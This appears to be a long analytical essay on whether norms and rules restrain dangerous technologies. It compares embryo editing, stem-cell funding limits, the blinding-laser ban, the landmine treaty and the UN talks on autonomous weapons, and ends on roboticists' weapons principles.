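None of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans raised the alarm in public. Some thought they had talked him out of it or that Chinese officials had approved it, and scientists normally keep one another's unpublished work confidential. They also had no obvious office to report it to. They expressed their disapproval only to He Jiankui, who ignored it.

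In 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a confidential way to report such cases. It also planned to review its proposals after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no review published by the end of 2025.

He Jiankui kept his work secret only until he had a result. He had hired an American publicist and recorded videos announcing the births because he expected admiration. Scientists who want credit for such work eventually have to disclose it, so they can't conceal it for long. A private clinic with discreet clients would have no such reason to come forward.

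#### Punishment and new rules

He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Zou and colleagues note that the 2003 guideline carried no criminal penalty, so the charge was practising medicine without a licence. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that by May 2025 he was out of prison and doing gene-editing research again, without the Chinese government's support.

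In 2020 China closed the gap by adding an article on research with human genes and embryos to its civil code and making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. Chinese guidelines from July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible at present, though they also say what would have to change before it could go ahead. Zou and colleagues find the guidelines friendlier in tone to innovation than earlier policies.

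Scientists abroad were divided over whether to tighten or loosen the rule. The organisers of the Hong Kong meeting condemned the experiment but said it was time to plan "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. A few months later several leading scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, called for a moratorium. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The scandal made it riskier to break the rule in China, but it did not make scientists more certain that the rule should be permanent.

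After the Chinese scandal, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said openly that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. He did not get the Russian authorities' approval and has not gone ahead. Unlike in the cloning cases, the scientist had a motive, a workable technique and a plan, so a rule very probably stopped him.

### How many countries forbid it

In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society summarises the results in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

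| Policy | Editing meant to lead to a birth | Editing in the laboratory only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prohibits | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibits, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permits | 0 | 11 |

The other countries had no clear position, or none at all.

Two of the survey's four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for strict limits on these technologies. They argue that 70 prohibitions put a global agreement within reach. The count is useful, but it includes guidelines and professional codes as well as laws. China's 2003 guideline was also a prohibition. The table shows how widely governments have stated the norm, but gives little information about what would happen to someone who broke it.

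### Companies that want to edit embryos

For about six years after the edited twins were born in China, almost nobody proposed making more edited babies. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who had edited embryos in an Oregon laboratory, said he had seen no sign in those years that anyone wanted to use embryo editing in patients, "but suddenly, in 2025, there are more than one". Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) names Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio as American companies that were considering doing so in 2025.

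Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, announced the first of these companies in August 2025 under the name Manhattan Project. NPR (2025) called it the first company to make such plans public, and Tie said she wanted to work "in the light". It closed in March 2026 after what she called a conflict between its founders. She immediately started another company, Origin Genomics, which promised in its launch statement to work only in the United States and under independent ethics review. By September 2026 it was testing its technology on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026).

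Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) revealed in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had worked in secret for months towards an edited baby. Its money came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his husband, and from Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its executives reportedly said in private that they had found a couple willing to take part. The founder, Lucas Harrington, denied this and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe.

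One reason for a company to look abroad is that Congress forbids the FDA to consider an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But no federal law stops a company from editing embryos in the laboratory with private money, as a Harvard law professor explains in a report reprinted by Jewish World Review. A company can therefore do nearly all the preparation in the United States and go abroad only to start the pregnancy.

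Katherine Long, one of the reporters who investigated Preventive, said on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. Baylis and colleagues found no country that explicitly permitted births from edited embryos in 2020, so the Emirates may have changed their rules since then or may allow only laboratory work. Tie hopes that "Right to Try" laws in several American states will get round the federal limits, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), but no court has tested this.

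If Preventive does go abroad, that will be a clear case of displacement, with American money and scientists producing a baby in another country. So far the companies have only announced intentions, raised money and worked on cells.

#### Is there a medical need?

Most couples who carry a genetic disease already have an alternative to editing embryos. A clinic can make several embryos by IVF, test them and implant one without the disease. This fails only when every embryo would inherit the faulty gene. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve such couples, for 19 disorders. Perhaps 200 couples in India are in this position because of the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

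CRISPR may also edit some cells of an embryo and miss others, or edit them differently. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without harming the embryo, so a good result from those cells does not show that the rest are sound. Newer methods make fewer mistakes, but scientists have barely tested them in human embryos.

The norm against editing embryos should be easy to keep when the goal is preventing disease, because few patients need editing and the risks are high. But some supporters want to enhance children. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a biologist who had founded his own company, said that editing had no real benefit against disease because clinics can test embryos instead. He thought nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Scientists doubt that anyone can deliver them, because a great many genes each influence intelligence slightly. But demand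 for enhancement could be far larger than demand for preventing rare diseases, and the norm has never had to withstand it.

Patents are another form of control. The Broad Institute, which licenses several versions of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences "prohibit any use for human germline modification". A company that ignored this could face a lawsuit in the United States, even if no criminal law applied. A clinic in a country without those patents would face less risk of being sued.

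#### The call for a ten-year moratorium

On 27 May 2025 three organisations of scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on edited babies. Their statement, as published by one of the three, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), gives three reasons: nobody has shown that the method is safe, few patients need it while other treatments are improving fast, and there is no agreement on the ethics. The three repeated the call that November, in response to news of the companies, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) made the case again.

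These organisations know the technology well, and their safety argument is strong. They also have an interest of their own, because a disaster with an edited baby could turn the public against all gene editing, including their members' treatments for patients who are already born.

The moratorium binds nobody, and Tie announced her first company about ten weeks after the call and her second after the organisations had repeated it. Unlike some of the scientists behind the appeal on mirror bacteria, the founders of these companies never agreed to hold back. The norm does seem to influence what they promise. Each company says it will prove safety first and, at least in public, talks about disease rather than enhancement. Whether they keep those promises will depend partly on investors, who may not wait ten years for a product.

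### What a limit on funding did to stem-cell research

Nobody can measure how many edited babies the norm has prevented, but there is much better data on a related dispute over stem cells from human embryos. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated these cells in 1998. The work destroyed embryos, which many Americans considered wrong. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. Private and state money could still legally fund all of this work.

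In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) set out to measure the policy's effect. They needed to estimate what would have happened without it, because the field was growing everywhere and other countries were investing more in science. Counting American papers before and after 2001 would not have separated the policy's effect from those trends.

They started with 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, as a measure of work that built on them. For comparison they chose RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. It too was a breakthrough of 1998, made largely in the United States and just as exciting to biologists, but the policy did not touch it. They then compared the growth of American and foreign work in both fields:

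relative American output = (American growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cells) ÷ (American growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference)

Suppose, as an invented example, that American stem-cell papers double while foreign ones quadruple. The ratio of American to foreign growth is then 0.5. If American papers on RNA interference triple while foreign ones increase 3.6-fold, the ratio for that field is about 0.83. Dividing 0.5 by 0.83 gives 0.6, so American stem-cell research is 40 per cent below the level that the comparison with RNA interference predicts. The study itself used a statistical model that also allowed for each paper's age and for differences between papers.

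| Period or group | American shortfall |
|---|---:|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |
| Average after the policy, top 25 universities | 33% |
| Average after the policy, other institutions | 46% |

The estimated shortfall was 35 to 40 per cent overall. It was largest in 2003, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

#### How the research recovered

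The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003. They could ask rich donors for money and afford the separate laboratories that the rules required for work on new cell lines. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. Less wealthy institutions depended more on federal grants and did not fully recover.

Other scientists found partners abroad. Britain, Israel, Singapore and several other countries had looser rules. Papers written only by Americans fell the most, while papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 and then showed no further effect. State governments also promised money, but the first state grants came only in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

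The policy therefore held back research for about three years, then mostly shifted it towards richer universities, private donors and foreign partners. Some scientists may also have switched to stem cells from adults or animals. When Furman and colleagues used those fields as the comparison, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They thought this comparison less reliable because scientists could move easily between the fields.

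The study has other weaknesses. The decline began in 2001, too early for a policy announced that August to explain most of it, so uncertainty after the presidential election probably contributed. Citations are an imperfect measure of research. And because the study compares the United States with other countries, it cannot show how much of the missing American work foreign laboratories did instead. But the study's result is easier to interpret than that of the study of American pathogen laws, where a surge in funding obscured the laws' effect.

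#### Why a stigma would work differently

Bush's rule limited who paid for the research but did not persuade biologists that the research was wrong. Most thought the rule was a mistake. A scientist who found private money could still publish in the best journals, recruit students and expect promotion, and Harvard could advertise its institute to donors.

A stigma among scientists would block many of those routes at once. Donors and foreign partners would hesitate, universities would refuse laboratory space, and journals would reject the papers, as *Nature* and *Science* rejected Huang's. The stigma would be harder to get round than a rule about grants, at least for anyone who wanted an academic career. Those who carried on would also have a reason to hide their work, as He Jiankui did when he concealed a pregnancy, whereas Harvard's scientists kept careful accounts of which microscope belonged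 to which grant. So neither the figure of 35 to 40 per cent nor the quick recovery can be applied to cloning or edited babies.

Furman and colleagues expected scientists to get around a restriction most easily when their field was exciting, other money was available, and they disagreed with the reasons for the restriction. Work on edited babies did not meet the last two conditions in 2018. Since 2025 it has had private investors and a small group of scientists and founders who disagree with the reasons for restricting it.

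## Blinding lasers, landmines and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The rules against cloning people and editing babies existed before anyone could do either well. Governments have seldom acted that early against a weapon, but in 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had clearly used one in battle. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which members can add protocols restricting particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any one of the current 128 can block a decision.

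Talks on landmines stalled in 1995 in the UN forum that banned blinding lasers the same year. The governments that wanted a landmine ban wrote a separate treaty. The forum has held talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 without producing a binding rule. Campaigners for such a rule often cite the laser ban as their model.

### How blinding lasers reached the agenda

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when most governments saw such weapons as science fiction, as Louise Doswald-Beck recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led the campaign, so her account is well informed but not neutral.

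The ICRC held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. Governments that opposed a rule against blinding lasers said it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other battle injuries. Many officials accepted that war should spare civilians but doubted that the law limited how badly an army could hurt enemy soldiers.

Because nobody had photographs of soldiers blinded by laser weapons, the ICRC drew on the existing stigma against gas. The cover of its 1994 brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?*, showed men blinded by gas in the First World War.

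In the spring of 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair. Its leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the main uses. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which clipped onto a rifle and could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer believe that the problem was decades away.

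The United States was the only country at the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, to oppose having a protocol at all. Human Rights Watch reported that American military lawyers considered it legal to blind enemy soldiers on purpose. That May, Human Rights Watch (1995) named ten American laser programmes and published details of them. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and said the United States would support negotiations.

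### What the protocol banned and what it left legal

The chairman set aside four half-days for lasers, because the conference's main business was landmines. Members adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. It forbids using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

Much of the argument was about the word "specifically". The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the final text applies the ban even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. The rule is therefore wider than Crootof's description of it as a test of primary purpose.

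Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage optical equipment, even if someone goes blind as a side effect. They may also use lasers that only dazzle. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers with ordinary range-finders could face war crimes charges, so the protocol makes governments responsible for training and other precautions. The German delegation objected that the conference should worry about potential victims rather than potential war criminals.

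The permission to attack optical equipment is the weakest part of the protocol. A laser aimed at an electronic sight may burn out the sensor without harming the user, but one aimed at binoculars passes through the glass and burns the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such an injury incidental. The Independent reported that Human Rights Watch welcomed the ban but called the protocol "seriously flawed" because of this exception.

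Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four others refused because such a ban would need inspections, and the conference had no time to negotiate them. Research, manufacture and possession therefore stayed legal, as they had for gas under the Geneva Protocol. But Austria secured the ban on transfers by pointing out that a member could otherwise sell the weapon to a non-member that would use it.

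### What happened to the American programmes

On 5 October 1995 the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the Laser Countermeasure System. The army had spent $23 million on it and planned to spend $17 million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*.

Officials gave different reasons. A Pentagon spokesman said the weapon had little real value and needed a backpack so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, John Gresham, an army project manager, blamed the public stigma of laser weapons and insisted that the device had never been meant for use against people.

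The new rules did not clearly require the cancellation. The Roanoke Times reported that the army had said in September that Perry's policy did not affect the weapon, because its official purpose was to defeat optical equipment. The protocol also allowed that purpose. The Pentagon could have defended the weapon legally, but it probably gave it up because a heavy device of doubtful value was not worth the embarrassment. A more useful weapon might have survived the same protests.

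The policy also gets credit for decisions it did not cause. Special Operations Command had decided against another laser, the Dazer, before Perry's announcement, and a spokesman said the decision and the announcement were unconnected.

Some of the work moved to dazzlers, lasers meant to overwhelm the eye only temporarily. Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998) says that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding weapons since 1995 but seemed to be modifying others, including Saber 203 and a version of the Laser Countermeasure System, for use as dazzlers. One green laser was a secret project to protect the White House from light aircraft. Whether a beam dazzles or blinds depends on its power, the distance and how long it stays on the eye, so engineers can do much the same work to develop either kind of weapon. American troops later used dazzlers to warn drivers at checkpoints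 in Iraq.

A blinding laser may have been used in war before the ban. Ratnasabapathy (1995) reports in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* that an American soldier lost the sight in one eye in the 1991 Gulf War after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims of such a weapon. However, an ordinary range-finder could have done the same damage, and one case is far from widespread use. The United States sent two laser systems to that war but did not use them.

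### Why armies agreed

American officers had a selfish reason to give up blinding lasers, much like the argument Meselson had used against anthrax. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum, says the ICRC warned that the weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and that its experts thought rich countries would have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. After that, American soldiers would be among the targets. Militaries came to believe they were better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

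The ban also took little away from them. They kept the lasers they relied on, and a soldier who could see an enemy well enough to blind him could usually shoot him. A Chinese company was selling exactly the kind of weapon under discussion, and China had taken no position before the conference, but its delegates negotiated readily and criticised one draft as too weak.

Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may explain why even countries outside the ban have not made or used blinding lasers. The Norinco leaflet casts doubt on the claim that none were made, and nobody inspects for compliance. The absence of blinded soldiers is better evidence of restraint, because several large wars have taken place since 1995 and doctors would have noticed many soldiers with burned retinas. It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the norm, because the weapon had few supporters even before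 the ban.

### Earlier rules against new weapons

The laser protocol was the first ban of its kind since the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, according to an ICRC statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). Inventors had made bullets that exploded on hitting a hard surface, to destroy ammunition wagons. By 1867 a newer type also exploded inside a human body. Russia had the bullet and offered to renounce it if others would. Nineteen states, nearly all of them European, joined the declaration.

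The bullets had some military value, so the ban on them is harder to dismiss than the ban on blinding lasers. But the signatories limited it to wars among themselves. Britain wanted that limit because it relied on better technology to make up for a small army, and it remained free to use the bullets in its colonies.

In the 1890s British forces adopted the dum-dum, a bullet that expands in the body. The government could truthfully say that the dum-dum did not break the wording of the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, but struggled to answer the charge that it broke the spirit. At The Hague in 1899 other governments extended the ban to expanding bullets over British objections. Some of those governments mainly wanted to deprive Britain of an advantage. By 1907 Britain had accepted the rule because defiance was damaging its reputation, though some officers still wanted the bullet.

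By contrast, the five-year ban on bombing from balloons, adopted at the same 1899 conference, lapsed once several powers had aircraft they hoped to use. Britain, which had refused that ban, wanted to renew it in 1907 because aircraft threatened its naval supremacy. States can therefore come to support a ban on a useful weapon when they expect their rivals to benefit from it.

Some scholars conclude from these cases that an early rule is worth having even when it fails, because later negotiators can build on it. The case of the bullets supports this view well. Bombing is weaker evidence, since detailed treaty rules on attacks from the air came only in 1977, after air forces had burned dozens of cities. The theory is also hard to disprove if every failure can count as groundwork for some later success.

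### Landmines and the Ottawa treaty

Governments had called the 1995 conference because mines were killing and maiming civilians long after wars ended. According to SIPRI, the conference completed only its work on lasers. Members disagreed over Western demands for inspections, among other issues, and a British diplomat told The Independent it would be better to adjourn and "spend time banging a few heads together". The new rules they agreed on in May 1996 restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them.

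That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come back to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Only states that already wanted a ban helped draft it, and they could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed. Members may not use, develop, make, keep or transfer these mines, and must destroy their stocks within four years.

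The Ottawa treaty defines anti-personnel mines as mines that a person sets off by approaching or touching them. A mine that a soldier fires by hand after seeing the enemy remains legal. In effect, governments accepted a rule that a human must decide when to fire one simple kind of weapon 17 years before the UN talks on autonomous weapons began.

#### States that never joined

China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all stayed outside the treaty, yet most of them changed some of their behaviour. The United States made no new anti-personnel mines after 1997, and between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024 its forces are thought to have used only one, in Afghanistan in 2002. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel announced limits on exports. The open trade in these mines almost disappeared, and the number of countries making them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen.

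Some of the decline in the landmine trade began before the treaty. Congress stopped American exports in 1992, early in the campaign. But a collapse in trade across so many countries is hard to explain without the norm, because mines were still cheap and armies knew how to use them. There were also fewer buyers, since most governments had promised not to buy mines.

The restraint was weakest in fighting. India and Pakistan laid mines along their border in 2001 and 2002, Myanmar's army has used them for years, and Russia has laid enormous numbers in Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in late 2024, although Ukraine is a party to the treaty banning them. Monitors counted roughly 9,000 people killed or injured worldwide by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024.

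#### The withdrawals from 2025

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave. The three Baltic states ceased to be members in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

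These governments had long borders or little territory to retreat into, and they had watched minefields slow armoured attacks in Ukraine. They also saw that the treaty did not bind Russia. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when an invasion seemed unlikely. This fits Scharre and Lamberth's prediction that states abandon restraint when a weapon becomes more valuable.

Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. Its government argued that weakening the stigma against landmines would harm civilians elsewhere. Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, but its choice shows that the Russian threat did not lead every neighbor to leave.

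Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

The states that withdrew did so openly and gave the notice the treaty required, unlike the Soviet Union, which secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. The norm also made it harder for Finland to return to using mines, because the country had destroyed about a million of them and could not simply take them out of storage. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland have talked about restarting production.

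### The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2016. In December 2021, after eight years of debate, they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the opponents, as Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*. In 2023 the members told the expert group to work out elements of a possible instrument by 2026.

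Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for a ban on autonomous weapons because a few people could use them in large numbers. An army needs a million soldiers to fire a million rifles, but if no weapon needs an operator, the number is limited only by money. A small group could then release thousands of cheap drones to hunt people of a certain age, sex or ethnicity. Russell therefore regards small anti-personnel drones as potential weapons of mass destruction. In a 2015 open letter, thousands of AI researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

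Russell's argument applies most strongly to cheap weapons that attack people. It gives much less reason to forbid an expensive missile that looks for warships.

The ICRC makes roughly this distinction. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from June 2026, proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target humans directly, and restrict the rest by type of target, place, duration and scale of use. In August, ICRC (2026) added that these weapons should attack only things that are military by nature, which would allow attacks on a tank but not on a bridge that becomes a target only because an army is crossing it.

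Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, puts more weight on dignity. It objects to machines reducing people to data and using patterns in that data to decide whether to kill them. This objection would apply even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

### The case against

The main obstacle to restricting autonomous weapons is their military value. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that finds its target on its own can still hit it. As jamming improves, armies have more reason to want autonomy.

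If fifty drones reach a ship within a minute, no officer can approve every shot in its defence. This is a strong argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but it has little force against the ICRC's proposal, which would regulate rather than ban guns that shoot at incoming drones and missiles.

Some roboticists, notably Ronald Arkin, have argued that machines could cause fewer civilian deaths. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can wait until it is sure of a target because nobody dies if the enemy shoots first. The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation. That is a good reason to be wary of claims made to sell weapons, but it does not refute Arkin, since human commanders chose most of the targets in those wars. Testing is a harder problem for Arkin, because an army can measure a weapon's error rate on a range, but the enemy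 will try to create conditions the designers did not foresee.

Unclear definitions also make autonomous weapons hard to regulate. In *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, Fleming (2025) traces weapons that find and attack targets automatically to an American torpedo of 1943, which homed in on the sound of German submarines. Negotiators must either count such a torpedo as autonomous, which would mean navies have used these weapons for more than eighty years, or say what a modern drone does differently. The Hoover Institution lists unclear definitions, dual use, rivalry between states and verification as the four main obstacles to regulating military AI by law.

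Human Rights Watch answered the dual-use objection in 2015 by proposing to ban research only if the technology could serve no other purpose or its developers explicitly intended it for autonomous weapons. This would protect research on self-driving cars, but it would also let a company write most of the software for an autonomous weapon as long as nobody stated the purpose.

Russia says existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary rules. In 2024 the United States supported a UN resolution on AI in the military, but the next year it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the text risked leading towards global governance of the technology.

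### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, as UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. By August 2026 they were asking governments to begin negotiating one. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

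The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held up the start in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, while a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist uses a looser test, describing the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If nearly all 98 belonged to the convention, they were a large majority of its members.

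The most detailed account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets to mark it as disputed. On Friday, a new draft called for a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what the term meant.

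Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions through the night. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for members to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

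Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and Jurist also names both as opponents, but Løvold's account of the final hours describes only Russian objections. The United States clearly did not want a treaty mandate, but it is uncertain whether it would have blocked one on its own.

The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, and any one of them can block both the text and that decision. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. This view has some merit, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" in ABC News' *Nations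 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What armies have fielded

Several kinds of weapon already attack without a further human decision. Warships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles since about 1980. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. These weapons attack equipment that gives off a distinctive signal, usually in places with few civilians.

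The evidence on autonomous weapons that target people is much weaker. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, which could be programmed to attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had chosen a target or killed anyone on its own, and the manufacturer denied that the drone worked that way.

Many drones in Ukraine now use software to guide the last part of the flight. A pilot picks out a vehicle, the drone locks on, and it keeps flying toward the target even if jamming cuts the link. Most definitions would not count this as an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. A Ukrainian company said in 2023 that its drones had also carried out some attacks without an operator, but outsiders could not confirm the claim.

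Published accounts differ on how far autonomous weapons are already in use. The ICRC says they "are already a reality". According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, they cause casualties every day in Ukraine. In August 2026, the Counter-IED Report's *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on lethal autonomous weapons* mentioned only "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones in battle. Much of the difference probably comes from whether a writer counts drones that lock onto a target a pilot has chosen as autonomous.

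The most cautious recent summary is an Associated Press report of 21 November 2026, carried by ABC News. It cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in combat in a few places but not widely. Activists have a reason to stress the danger but also a reason to say there is still time to act, so their interests don't show whether they are more likely to overstate or understate the drones' use. Their claim is hard to check because video of an attack seldom shows whether a person approved it, and armies do not publish their software settings.

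### What the laser campaign had that this one lacks

| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to armies | Low | Moderate, higher on a threatened border | High and rising |
| Already in service | A few systems near production | Tens of millions of mines | Homing weapons and defensive guns, with drones following |
| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs, often civilians' | The same as from other weapons |
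| How an outsider recognises one | By its beam and sales claims, with difficulty | By its trigger | Mostly by its software |
| United States | Changed sides to support a ban | Stayed out, but limited its own use | Prefers voluntary rules |
| Russia | Accepted the protocol | Stayed out | Refused to "negotiate" |

The most important difference between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is that the lasers had little military value. In 1995 the Pentagon could cancel its most advanced blinding weapon and lose almost nothing, but a government that gave up autonomous drones today would expect to lose battles to one that had them. The argument about proliferation is also weaker than it was against lasers. Autonomous drones may be just as cheap, but many states are already developing them, and each can say it needs its own for protection against the others.

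Campaigners against laser weapons could appeal to a specific horror, that of being blinded. Being shot by an autonomous weapon causes the same wounds as being shot by a soldier, so campaigners must persuade governments to object to how the decision to shoot was made. The landmine campaign shows that this is possible, but it also had thousands of living victims who could describe what the weapon had done to them.

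The ICRC's proposal is meant to be narrow, like the laser rule, and concentrates on weapons that target people. Armies could keep their missile defences and their weapons against tanks and ships, but they would have to give up drones that hunt infantry, which are among the weapons an army short of soldiers would most want.

Løvold thinks governments that want rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention, as they did with landmines. A group of willing states could write a treaty much faster than the expert group could, and the Ottawa experience suggests that such a treaty might discourage exports and embarrass some non-members. It would begin without Russia and probably without the United States. Its backers would also have to win over countries such as Finland and Poland, which have just left the landmine ban because Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, never joined it.

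## AI researchers' pledges and company rules on weapons

Roboticists began writing their own rules about weapons in 2010, four years before the UN talks on autonomous weapons opened. AI researchers, a Korean university and several American companies later made promises too. The promises covered less than many people assumed, and Google and OpenAI have since dropped or narrowed theirs.

### The first principles and pledges

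In September 2010, two British research councils invited roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and people from the arts to a retreat. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the five principles the group drafted. The first is that nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security".

This purpose rule exempts the main customers for armed robots, so it could restrain little except private sales, such as armed guard robots for warehouses. The drafters admitted that it would cost companies some business, but thought the public would not accept robots in everyday life without it. They were stricter about self-defence, and deleted a phrase that would have let owners arm a robot against thieves and vandals.

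Bryson (2016), one of the drafters, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics worried most that people were eager to treat robots as persons, because a company or government could then blame the robot for what it had done. Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, attacks the national security exception on ethical and legal grounds.

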